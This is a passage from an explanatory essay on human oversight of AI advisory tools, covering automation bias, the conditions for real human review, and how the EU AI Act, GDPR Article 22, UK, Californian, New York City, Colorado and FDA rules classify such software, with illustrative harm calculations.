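An officer who decides first still ends up comparing her view with a single recommendation. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) criticises cognitive forcing for this reason, since the designs still explain only the machine's decision. It proposes that software should instead give people the evidence for and against each option, to help them test their own hypotheses. Foss likewise suggests that competing approaches, each with its assumptions stated, may support judgement better than one persuasive recommendation.

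This is probably the most promising remedy for the financial adviser with three equally sound funds. There is no error for her to catch, but she could see that one fund has lower fees and another is easier to sell, and choose according to what her client needs. A loan officer could see the best case for approving an application next to the best case for refusing it.

There is not yet enough evidence to say how well this works, and giving people only part of an answer can have drawbacks. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which partial AI solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but less than complete solutions did. Rival options can also share a mistake. If the software used the wrong credit limit, the cases for approval and refusal that the officer reads will both contain it.

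### Minimum conditions for a real check

According to Heil, Foss names three requirements for real oversight: expertise, independent judgement and effective authority, which includes having enough time and not being pressured to approve. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a similar conclusion in September 2026. Digital Society & Policy's *Human rights in the loop* (2026) reports that the committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. The article adds that they need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

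These requirements are sensible, but an organisation could claim to meet all of them without evidence. The bail judges had expertise, legal independence and undoubted authority, and most of their overrides were still no better than random. For sign-off to be a real check on a particular kind of error, at least five things have to be true:

- **Separate evidence.** The reviewer can get information about the case that does not come from the tool.
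- **Ability to recognise the error.** That information would reveal the error to someone with her skills.
- **Time.** Her workload lets her look at it before she signs.
- **Power to disagree.** She can change the outcome, and doing so costs her no more than agreeing.
- **A record of helping.** Tests show that her overrides prevent more harm than they cause.

An organisation can check the first four by looking at the reviewer's screen, files, workload and rules. To check the fifth, it needs planted errors, outcomes or some other standard of a good decision. When there is no right answer, as with the three funds, it can at least test whether the reviewer's choice changes with the order of the list.

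The same officer can meet these conditions for one kind of error, such as a florist's misread income, but not for another, such as a missing credit limit, so an organisation has to test each kind separately.

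## How laws class advisory tools

Lawmakers have to classify advisory tools before anyone has tested what errors people make when using them. Under the EU AI Act, a tool's class depends mainly on its purpose. Under other laws, it depends on how strongly the tool's output influences a decision, how much a person takes part, or whether the user can review the basis for a recommendation. The same loan software can therefore fall under one law and outside another, and only some of these laws take account of what the loan officer using it actually does.

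### Classing a tool by its purpose

Under Article 6(2) of the AI Act, a system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and essential services. The list includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, and systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The software that passed 20 of 400 applicants to a manager would fall into the second group.

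According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026), only a system's intended purpose determines whether Annex III applies. Human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because it doesn't change what the system is for. A loan tool is therefore in the same class whether officers review every recommendation carefully or approve them all unread. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with the high-risk class, so a provider can't avoid that class by promising oversight.

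The intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The provider has to classify the system before putting it on the market, and so before anyone has relied on it. The Commission distinguishes this purpose from foreseeable misuse, which is defined as use outside that purpose. If a company sells software that summarises loan files, and loan officers start treating an unfavourable summary as a reason to refuse a loan, their reliance alone wouldn't make the software high-risk.

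Providers can exploit this only to a limited extent. If a company markets an AI model as suitable for almost anything, the Commission would treat lending as one of its intended purposes. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service wouldn't change that if the rest of the marketing promoted them. A bank that repurposes an ordinary system in a way that makes it high-risk can also acquire the provider's duties.

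Splitting a tool into harmless-looking parts doesn't keep it out of the class. One program might read payslips, another estimate each applicant's risk and a third sort the applicants. If their joint output materially influences decisions about people's loans, the Commission would judge them as a single system. It would treat AI agents that work together the same way. A program can stay outside the class if it does only clerical work, is genuinely separable and does not feed into outputs that influence individual decisions.

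The draft isn't binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's update *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission intended to adopt the final version by the end of the year, but the Commission had not published it by early December.

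Lawmakers postponed the duties for Annex III systems by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready, according to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex. If even one copy of a system was lawfully on the market before the Act's cut-off date, the provider can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until its design changes significantly. A provider that retrains its loan model every year would have to work out whether retraining counts as a significant change.

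### Company loans and investments

The credit entry covers only "natural persons", meaning people rather than companies, so software that assesses a company by its accounts is not high-risk. The Commission would also exclude a check on an owner who backs a company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. The model that recommended trade credit in the slider experiment would therefore fall outside the entry, at least when it assessed companies.

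The Commission counts sole traders as natural persons, but one of its examples excludes a tool that scores the owner of an unincorporated business using only business data. The distinction between business and personal data may be difficult to apply to a florist who trades under her own name, because her business and personal money are not separate.

The kind of credit matters too, because the entry concerns access to essential services. The Commission counts ordinary loans, mortgages, overdrafts and credit card limit increases as essential, but not travel loans, premium credit cards or loans for margin trading. A provider that wants to stay outside the class has to show that its tool serves only non-essential products. A tool that only sets interest rates is also outside the class, unless the same system assesses creditworthiness.

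Another exception covers tools that detect financial fraud. The Commission reads it as applying when fraud detection is the tool's main purpose, even if the output may later be used in the credit assessment. An honest applicant could therefore be refused a loan because of a false fraud warning from a tool that is not classed as high-risk.

Annex III has no entry for tools that rank investments. The Commission lists buying stocks and securities as non-essential services, and it excludes software that assesses whether a product suits a customer. The software that lists funds for a financial adviser would therefore not be high-risk, even if she always bought the first one. Personal pensions are a partial exception, because the Commission would include them in the entry on risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance.

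Financial law fills some of this gap. Under the EU's investment rules, a firm that gives advice through a fully or partly automated system is still responsible for checking that the advice suits the client, and the client can hold the firm to that. But the software's developer doesn't have to meet the AI Act's duties on testing, documentation and human oversight.

The Commission can add uses to Annex III. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, a copy of the Act as amended in July 2026, lists the criteria the Commission must consider, including whether a person can override the system, whether the people affected can realistically opt out of its outcome, and whether the harm is easy to reverse. The Commission therefore considers the possibility of an override when deciding whether to add a type of use, but that possibility doesn't affect the class of a particular product.

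A new entry also has to fit into one of the eight existing areas. Essential services would be the natural place for a tool that ranks investments, but the draft describes buying securities as non-essential. The Commission would struggle to justify such an entry unless it changed its view.

### The exemption for tools without influence

Some systems on the list are not classed as high-risk because they have too little influence on the decision. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition*, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, explains that such a system has no effect on the substance of a decision and therefore none on its outcome.

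A provider can claim the exemption if its system meets any one of these conditions:

- **It performs a narrow procedural task.** Software could convert scanned payslips into text or flag incomplete forms.
- **It improves the result of finished human work.** Once an officer has decided, software could make her letter clearer, but it could not replace her conclusion with a different one.
- **It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them.** Software could show that a branch's refusals had become less consistent, but only a proper human review could then change an earlier assessment.
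- **It prepares for an assessment.** Software could index the file or find the bank's lending rules, without evaluating the applicant.

The Commission interprets these conditions narrowly. In its view, a tool that scores or ranks its input does more than a narrow procedural task, and a tool that produces a specific recommendation plays "a decisive role" and so does more than a preparatory task. Sorting applications by arrival date could qualify for the exemption, but sorting them by risk of default could not.

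Adding a human reviewer doesn't qualify a tool for the exemption either. The Commission accepts that a person's role can help show that a task is procedural or preparatory, but the provider still has to prove that the task fits one of the conditions.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically processes personal data to evaluate something about them. The Commission's examples of what profiling can analyse or predict include a person's economic situation and reliability. Software that predicts from an applicant's payment history whether he will repay is profiling him, so it would remain high-risk even if it met one of the four conditions.

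Providers decide for themselves whether their system qualifies. Article 6(4) requires them to document their assessment before putting the system on the market, register the system, and show the assessment to a national authority on request (European Commission, *Article 6*).

Under the draft, a tool's intended role determines whether it counts as "materially influencing" a decision, so nobody has to measure its actual influence. If a European university repeated the American admissions experiment and found that its scores had little or no effect, it still could not use that result to exempt its tool, because the score evaluates individual applicants and Annex III covers admissions.

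### When a lender's reliance makes a score a decision

An older rule in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, can depend on how people use a score. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. On 7 December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), the EU Court of Justice rejected the argument that credit agencies make no such decisions because they only supply scores to lenders.

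A lender refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. When the applicant asked SCHUFA about the data it held, SCHUFA disclosed the score and explained in general terms how it calculated scores, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions. A court in Wiesbaden asked the EU Court whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22.

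The EU Court went through the parts of Article 22 in turn:

1. **There must be a decision.** The Court gave the word a broad meaning, which can include calculating the probability that someone will repay.
2. **It must rest solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA produced the probability automatically, and doing so was profiling.
3. **It must have a legal or similarly significant effect.** The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. A score with that much influence on the lender affects the applicant significantly.

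The Court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person scored.

The Court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would not have made an automated decision, so the applicant could not use the GDPR's right to information about the logic of such decisions against it. The bank probably could not explain the score, because it usually doesn't know how the agency calculated it. The applicant would then have nobody to ask about a score that had in effect settled the matter.

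The judgment doesn't ban credit scores. Article 22 allows automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, state a point of view and contest the decision.

In a later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

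The Court did not say how much reliance counts as drawing "strongly" on a score. The Wiesbaden finding that low scores almost always led to refusals is only a kind of agreement rate. A regulator who treated it as proof of reliance could wrongly count a careful lender as reliant because its officers happened to agree with an accurate score.

It is less clear how the judgment applies to a bank that calculates its own scores. The bank holds the information about the scoring method and makes the final decision, so the applicant knows whom to ask, and the Court's argument about a gap in protection is much weaker. The main issue is then whether the loan officer has a real part in the decision. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a company can't avoid Article 22 with token human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the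 decision and must consider all the relevant data.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed changing Article 22 to let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

### How much a person takes part

UK legislation now includes a similar idea. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 with provisions that took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. To judge whether involvement is meaningful, a lender must consider, among other things, how far profiling led to the decision. The government can specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

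UK lenders may make solely automated decisions more freely than before, unless they use especially sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about significant decisions of this kind, let them respond and contest the outcome, and have a person intervene on request.

Since this test applies to each decision, the same tool can be used with meaningful human involvement in some decisions and without it in others. If the loan officer studies twelve files in a morning and clicks through the other twenty-eight, she is meaningfully involved in those twelve decisions but probably not in the rest. The bank couldn't tell the two groups apart from its log of decisions, though it might be able to from the time she spent on each file.

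California's rules on automated decision-making technology define human involvement more precisely. The state's privacy agency applies them to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces a person if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. For human involvement to count, the person must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
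- review and analyse the output together with any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses that use the technology for significant decisions must comply with the duties on its use from 1 January 2027. These include telling people before using it, explaining how it reached its output and, with exceptions, letting them opt out.

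An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, including a score that a human reviewer uses as a primary factor. The agency removed this wording. The final definition therefore does not cover a score that a loan officer weighs more heavily than anything else in the file, provided that she reviews the file and could decide otherwise.

California's privacy rules would affect few bank loans because the state's privacy law exempts personal information that falls under the federal financial privacy law, which covers most of what a bank collects for a consumer loan. The state's separate employment rules, in effect since October 2025, include systems that merely facilitate a human decision, so a ranking of job applicants can fall under them even if a manager reads every application.

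Under New York City's Local Law 144, whether a tool is covered depends on how much weight the employer gives its output. The law applies to software that issues a score, classification or recommendation to "substantially assist or replace" discretion in hiring and promotion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including a person's judgement.

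An employer with a covered tool must arrange an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The city has enforced these duties since July 2023. If software removes 380 of 400 applicants and nobody reviews them, the employer has relied on its output alone, so the law applies. It is less clear whether the law applies when a manager reads a score along with a CV. Few managers give each criterion a written weight, so an employer could describe the score as one of several equally important factors.

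The employer usually decides for itself whether the law applies to its tool, and outsiders can't easily check that decision. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues looked at 391 employers and found only 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many had decided it didn't apply to their tools.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 set a lower threshold. It defined a system as high-risk if it made, or was a "substantial factor" in making, a consequential decision, such as one about lending or employment. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome. An officer who read a score and ignored it 49 times in 50 would still have been using a high-risk system, because the score could have altered her decision.

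That definition never took effect. Colorado postponed the Act from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. The EU's exemption uses a similar phrase, but under the EU draft, influence depends on the provider's intended purpose, while Colorado's wording refers to the output's role in the decision. A bank in Colorado might therefore need evidence of how its officers use the score.

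### Whether a professional can review the basis

In American medicine, the legal status of advisory software depends partly on whether the doctor can check its reasoning. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets four criteria:

- it does not analyse medical images, or signals such as those from a heart monitor;
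- it displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as clinical guidelines;
- it supports a health professional, or gives her recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition;
- it enables her to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she isn't meant to rely primarily on them.

The mammography and X-ray systems described earlier would fail because they analyse images, even if they came with good explanations. For software that works from a patient's written record, much depends on whether the doctor can independently review its advice. The FDA expects a plain-language description of how the software works and what data its developers used. The software should also flag relevant gaps to the doctor, such as missing or corrupted patient information. A loan tool built to that standard would have to show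 the loan officer that the credit limit was missing and that it had used the highest past balance instead.

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA used automation bias to justify a strict reading of the criteria. It warned that people may be more likely to overrely on software that gives one specific answer than on software that lists options, and it considered the danger greater when doctors have little time to consider other information. The FDA therefore generally treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation or supported urgent decisions.

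The FDA relaxed this position in January 2026. It says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This removes an incentive for developers to add inferior options just to produce a list. But more doctors will now see a single recommendation from software that the FDA has not reviewed.

The test depends on what the software makes possible, regardless of how doctors use it. Software can qualify as a non-device if its developer provides a clear explanation, even if no doctor opens it. An opaque tool is a device however suspicious doctors are of it.

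### Being aware of automation bias

The AI Act addresses reliance once a system is classed as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it. Article 14(4)(b), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. The provision uses the term "automation bias" for this tendency. It applies in particular to advisory tools, meaning systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions.

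In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names. They find no explanation for this choice in the Act's legislative history. An overseer could also anchor on a number or look only for evidence that confirms her first impression, but the Act doesn't mention either tendency.

Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that the duty to enable awareness falls on the provider, while some of the main causes of automation bias lie in the workplace. A software company can put a warning on the screen, but the bank decides whether a loan officer gets forty files in a morning or has to justify every override to her manager. The Act gives deployers some oversight duties too, but they think the division of duties still doesn't match the causes of the bias.

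They also doubt that regulators can enforce a duty to make users aware of automation bias. An officer may know about the bias and still follow a wrong recommendation, or decide correctly without knowing about it, so her decisions don't prove whether the provider made her aware. A provider could presumably point to a page in the manual or a training video, and an authority would find it hard to show that this wasn't enough.

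Laux and Ruschemeier question whether the Act should regulate the risk of automation bias directly or only require awareness of it. They propose that the Act's technical standards refer to current research on the bias and on how people work with AI. Providers who follow such standards are presumed to comply with the Act, so a good standard could turn a vague duty into specific design requirements.

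Those standards are mostly unfinished. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard for providers of AI systems, on quality management.

### One loan tool under each test

The table applies these rules to the opaque loan-ranking software, used by an officer who usually clicks without reading the file. The last column shows what would change if she read every file and formed her own view.

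| Rule | What decides the matter | Result for the loan tool | If she read every file |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex III | The purpose the provider intends | High-risk, with duties from 2 December 2027 | No change |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) exemption | Whether the task meets one of four conditions without profiling anyone | Not exempt, because it scores and profiles applicants | No change |
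| GDPR, Article 22, after SCHUFA | How strongly the lender draws on the score | Probably an automated decision if an agency supplies the score; less clear if the bank calculates it | Might no longer be an automated decision |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Whether a person is meaningfully involved in each decision | Solely automated when she clicks without considering the file | Not solely automated |
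| California privacy rules | Whether a person understands the output, reviews it with other information and can change the decision | Meets the definition, but most bank loan data is exempt | Falls outside the definition |
| New York City Local Law 144 | How much weight the output has in hiring or promotion | Outside, because it concerns loans; a hiring tool used this way would be covered | A hiring tool could fall outside if its score did not outweigh other criteria |
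| Colorado's 2024 Act, now replaced | Whether the output assists the decision and could alter it | Would have been high-risk | No change if she still used the score |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Whether the output materially influences the decision | Probably covered | Could fall outside if the score no longer affected outcomes |
| US rule on clinical decision support | Whether a professional can independently review the basis, among other criteria | Outside, because it isn't medical; an equally opaque medical tool would be a device | No change |

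## Whether reliance should decide the class

If the loan officer began to read every file and form her own view, some laws might stop covering her software, while the EU AI Act would class it exactly as before. The argument that a law should respond to such a change has three premises:

1. Lawmakers class tools to limit the harm that the tools' errors cause.
2. An advisory tool's errors cause harm to the extent that people rely on it.
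3. Sign-off does not by itself lower reliance.

If all three premises are true, the class should depend on how much people rely on the tool and on what is at stake, regardless of who formally makes the decision. The full argument is a reconstruction from premises that regulators and researchers have defended separately, usually for other purposes.

### Support for the premises

The European Commission comes close to stating the first premise. It explains that Annex III lists uses that pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and that the duties on high-risk systems exist to make sure someone assesses and reduces those risks.

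Advisory tools can also cause harm that has nothing to do with wrong advice. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating AI agents that organisations build for their own use, gives decision support systems a low autonomy rating because a person makes the final decision. Its example averages 1.42, below the 1.5 at which the medium tier begins. The scheme still puts it in the high-risk tier because one top score is enough, and some of these systems get one for handling clinical or financial records. A leak of loan files would harm applicants even if every loan officer ignored the software's advice. Reliance can therefore decide only the part of a tool's class that concerns wrong advice.

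The clearest support for the second premise is FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), draft guidance for drug companies. It rates a model's risk by how much the model's output contributes compared with other evidence (model influence) and how serious the result of a wrong decision would be (decision consequence).

In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model's output alone determines which trial participants may go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours under observation. The model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision are both high, so the risk is high. In another example, a model uses images to check whether vials of an injectable drug contain the right amount. A wrong amount could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high, but the manufacturer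 also measures a sample from every batch, so the model's influence is low and the overall risk is medium.

The sample is a much stronger check than a loan officer who glances at a file after seeing the score, because it is a physical measurement that doesn't depend on the model. The FDA also judges influence by the model's planned role, so a manufacturer that took the measurements and ignored them would get the same rating. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) proposes the same two factors and includes in the consequence whether anyone could detect the error before it did harm. That would raise the rating of a loan tool, because banks rarely discover wrong refusals.

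The evidence for the third premise includes cases described earlier, such as the pilots who shut down an engine and the Polish clerks who almost never changed a profile. Lee and colleagues add research by Sele and Chugunova, who found that human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. Lee and colleagues also cite a randomised trial by Imai and colleagues, in which giving judges a pretrial risk score made little difference to their decisions overall. The trial is compatible with the premise, which is only that sign-off isn't enough to keep reliance low, but it shows that a regulator can't assume heavy reliance just because a tool gives advice.

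The argument also needs a fourth premise, that someone can measure reliance on a tool accurately and cheaply enough to base a law on the result. Without such a measurement, reliance would be useless for classifying products even if it determined most of the harm. Most of the serious objections concern this premise.

### Calculating expected harm

The first two premises suggest a formula:

expected harm = cases × tool error rate × share of those errors that change the decision for the worse × harm per wrong decision

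The third factor measures reliance. It leaves out mistakes that people would have made anyway, so it is usually lower than the wrong-advice acceptance rate (20% instead of 100% for officer B in the earlier example).

Suppose a lawmaker adds up each product's expected yearly harm across all its customers and classes the product as high-stakes if the total exceeds €1 million. The threshold and the figures below are invented.

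Banks use a loan-ranking tool for 100,000 applications a year, and it is wrong about 10% of them. A wrong decision costs someone €1,000 on average. If loan officers mostly accept the rankings without checking them, 40% of the 10,000 errors might change a decision for the worse, which makes 4,000 wrong decisions and €4 million of harm. If officers form their own view of each file and the share of errors that change a decision for the worse falls to 5%, the harm is €500,000. The tool's class changes when that share passes 10%.

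**A shortlisting tool whose rejects nobody sees.** Employers use it for 1,000 vacancies with 400 applications each. It passes 20 applicants to a manager, who hires three. For each vacancy it wrongly excludes four people who belonged among the 20, so it makes 4,000 such errors. Each of these people loses a 3-in-20 chance of the job. If the job is worth €5,000 more to them than their next best option, the lost chance is worth €750. Nobody reads the rejected applications, so every error takes effect, and the harm is €3 million. (Other people get those places, so this is a loss to the excluded applicants and not to society as a whole.)

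But if recruiters read the 60 applications just below the cut-off and reinstated three-quarters of the wrongly excluded applicants, the harm would fall to €750,000.

One example is a tool that ranks banks where company treasurers can deposit spare cash. Treasurers use it for 2,000 deposits a year, each of €10 million for three months. In 10% of cases, the top-ranked bank pays 0.1 percentage points less interest than an equally safe one, which costs the company €2,500 per deposit. Even if treasurers always chose the top-ranked bank, the harm would be only €500,000 a year, so reliance can't change the tool's class.

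Rare losses could change it, though. Suppose one in 1,000 of the tool's wrong recommendations leads the company to a bank that fails, and the company loses €5 million. This adds €5,000 to the average harm and raises the total at full reliance to €1.5 million. A lawmaker might still leave the tool out, because the company chose it and can bear a loss better than a family can.

Banks use a document summariser on 500,000 loan files a year, and 4% of its summaries omit or distort something important. If officers use the summary only to find their way around the file, perhaps 1% of those 20,000 errors change a decision for the worse. At €1,000 per worsened decision, the annual harm is €200,000. If officers stop opening the files and the share rises to 20%, the harm is €4 million.

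| Tool | Harm if every error took effect | Harm with light reliance | Harm with heavy reliance | Share of errors at which the class changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan ranker | €10 million | €0.5 million (5%) | €4 million (40%) | 10% |
| Shortlisting tool | €3 million | €0.75 million (25%) | €3 million (100%) | 33% |
| Deposit ranking | €0.5 million | €0.1 million (20%) | €0.4 million (80%) | None, unless rare bank failures count |
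| Document summariser | €20 million | €0.2 million (1%) | €4 million (20%) | 5% |

Reliance therefore changes the class of the loan ranker and the summariser. It changes the class of the shortlisting tool only if someone reads the rejected applications, and it doesn't affect the deposit ranking. The summariser is the most sensitive of the four to reliance, because it handles so many files that even a small increase does a lot of harm.

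These results depend on rough guesses about harm. If a wrong loan decision cost between €300 and €3,000, heavy reliance on the loan ranker would cause between €1.2 million and €12 million of harm, and the tool would be high-stakes throughout that range. With light reliance, the harm would be between €150,000 and €1.5 million, and the class would be uncertain.

Counting total harm also favours users with few cases. If a bank built its own ranker for 5,000 applications and relied on it just as heavily, the harm would total only €200,000, although each applicant would face the same risk. The FDA's two factors do not include the number of cases, and a law that aims to protect individuals could also leave it out.

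Another weakness of multiplication is that a very small number can offset a severe harm. A tool that rarely errs may still contribute to a wrongful imprisonment. In the FDA's vial example, the risk stays medium despite the model's low influence because the consequence is so serious. Lawmakers could likewise set a minimum class for tools whose errors can deprive someone of life or liberty.

The formula also works only when there are errors to count, so it can't be applied to the financial adviser choosing among three equally sound funds, even if she always picks the first. A lawmaker worried about software steering her clients' money would need a different reason to regulate it, such as the danger of many investors making the same trade.

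### Objections to measuring reliance

A provider has to know its product's class before selling it, when nobody has relied on it yet. The product's error rate in real use can't be observed at that point either, so developers estimate it with tests before release. They can also estimate reliance by testing users. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) mentions that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their software lets doctors review the basis for its recommendations.

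However, tests are a worse guide to people's behaviour than to a model's accuracy. People probably check a tool's advice more carefully when they know someone is watching. Reliance also changes over time. The Virginia judges used their risk scores less as the years passed, while a loan officer who has seen a thousand good recommendations may come to rely on them more. Any class based on a trial should therefore be provisional.

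Reliance also varies between users, and between one user's decisions. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (the UK's data protection regulator), describes how a hiring manager using an automated recruitment tool may weigh up a successful candidate's score, profile and responses but reject another candidate with a click because of a low score. If the class followed each user's habits, the same loan software could be classed as high-stakes in one bank branch but not another. Its developer doesn't control the workload at either branch and couldn't tell which duties applied. The European Commission, by contrast, stresses that a system's class under the AI Act has the same effect in every member state.

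This objection defeats the simplest version of the proposal, in which a product has the same class everywhere, based on one measure of reliance. Splitting the duties between developers and their customers would avoid much of the problem. The developer's class could depend on the heaviest reliance it should reasonably expect among its customers. A bank that shows its officers check the advice could then drop some of its own duties, such as extra monitoring, but the developer would still have to test and document the product.

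Firms might also stage overrides. If a low override rate led to heavier duties, a bank could tell its officers to override 5% of recommendations. Suppose an officer with 5,000 files does this at random, and the tool is right 90% of the time. Her 250 overrides would correct 25 wrong recommendations and reverse 225 right ones, raising the number of errors from 500 to 700. Laux and Ruschemeier see a similar danger in the current AI Act. Its warnings cover only relying on AI too much, so providers may have an incentive to design tools that lead people to reject too many recommendations.

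An override rate is therefore a bad legal test. The formula instead uses the share of the tool's errors that change a decision for the worse. Random overrides hardly affect that share, because the officer still accepts 95% of the wrong recommendations. To lower it substantially without also rejecting most of the good advice, officers have to recognise wrong advice, which is what the law is meant to encourage. A bank could still cheat by sending its best officers to the test or warning them of the date, so an independent tester should choose the officers and the date.

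### Whether the test punishes accuracy

The formula includes the error rate, which partly addresses the objection that counting reliance unfairly burdens accurate tools because people follow them more. Suppose a new version of the loan ranker is wrong in 2% of cases instead of 10%. Officers then check it less, and 90% of its errors change a decision for the worse instead of 40%. The number of wrong decisions the tool causes still falls from 4,000 to 1,800, and the harm from €4 million to €1.8 million. With an error rate below 1%, the tool would leave the high-stakes class even if officers followed it every time.

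But the formula counts only the mistakes a tool causes, not those it prevents. If officers without software would decide 15,000 of the 100,000 applications wrongly, and the new version prevents 13,000 of those mistakes while causing 1,800 others, applicants as a group are much better off with it. Yet a bank could escape the duties by giving up the software and returning to 15,000 mistakes.

The usual reply is that a high class is not a ban, as the Commission points out. The testing it requires can also show a bank whether the error rate is really 2% and whether the remaining errors fall mostly on one group, such as gig workers. But the reply fails if the duties cost so much that banks abandon a better tool, because the class then does more harm than good.

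Reliance could help lawmakers choose the duties as well as the class. When officers follow an accurate tool almost every time, spending on testing the tool and handling applicants' complaints will probably prevent more harm than spending on having officers review each file. When a tool is less accurate and officers often correct it, giving them enough time and training matters more.

### The case for classing by purpose

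A lawmaker could accept the whole argument about harm and still prefer to class tools by purpose. Companies buy software that scores applicants because they intend to use the scores. In high-stakes fields, a tool's purpose is therefore a reasonable guide to reliance, and a regulator can observe that purpose without running experiments. If nine in ten credit-scoring tools strongly influence loan decisions, measuring reliance would change the class of only one in ten.

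Classifying a tool by its purpose also allows the class to be set before release, when developers have to choose training data and design the screen. Changing either later may be expensive. If the class rises only after people have come to rely on the tool, some of the harm has already happened. A class based on reliance would be unstable too, because a bank's reliance can change whenever it hires new officers or gives them more files, whereas a tool's purpose usually stays the same.

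A rule based on purpose is also easier to apply. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026) turned the AI Act's classification rules into a web application in which the user reaches a risk category by choosing from fixed answers to a sequence of questions. A small company can say what its product is for, but it can't tell from its own records how many of the product's errors changed a customer's decision.

British experience suggests that firms struggle to judge human involvement. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and found that many of those using automated recruitment were likely making solely automated decisions. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, employers did not realise this. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also reports that organisations apply the idea of meaningful human involvement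 inconsistently. If firms can't tell whether a person is meaningfully involved, few will estimate reliance correctly without help.

Courts would also have difficulty judging reliance. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single decision rarely proves automation bias, and that re-enacting an oversight process as an experiment would probably cost too much. They expect courts to depend on experts who review the working conditions, for example by checking time stamps for signs of inattention. If a tool's purpose decided its class, nobody would have to prove reliance, and firms would gain nothing from staging human review.

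These are good reasons to classify tools by purpose when they openly score or rank people in fields such as lending and hiring. They are weaker for tools that people use in ways their makers did not plan. The document summariser could cause as much harm as the loan ranker, but if its provider never intended it for loan decisions, a rule based on purpose would miss it and leave applicants unprotected. The same rule would waste money by covering an admissions score that hardly influences anyone.

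Classifying tools by purpose is also more complicated than it looks. The Commission decides whether a task is merely preparatory by considering its role in the decision-making process and how close it is to the final human decision. Providers claiming the exemption for preparatory tasks already have to judge their tool's influence, if only on paper.

### How to test for reliance

Others besides Green want evidence that oversight works. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest the "gold standard" could be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, though they doubt lawmakers would require this for every high-risk system, given the cost. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, suggests "mystery shopping", in which a firm supplies misleading information to check that its reviewers' input is meaningful. These ideas could be combined into one procedure.

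The classification would start from the assumption that every error takes effect. The deposit ranking stays below €1 million even then, so its provider needs no trial. The other three tools would count as high-stakes until their providers showed otherwise.

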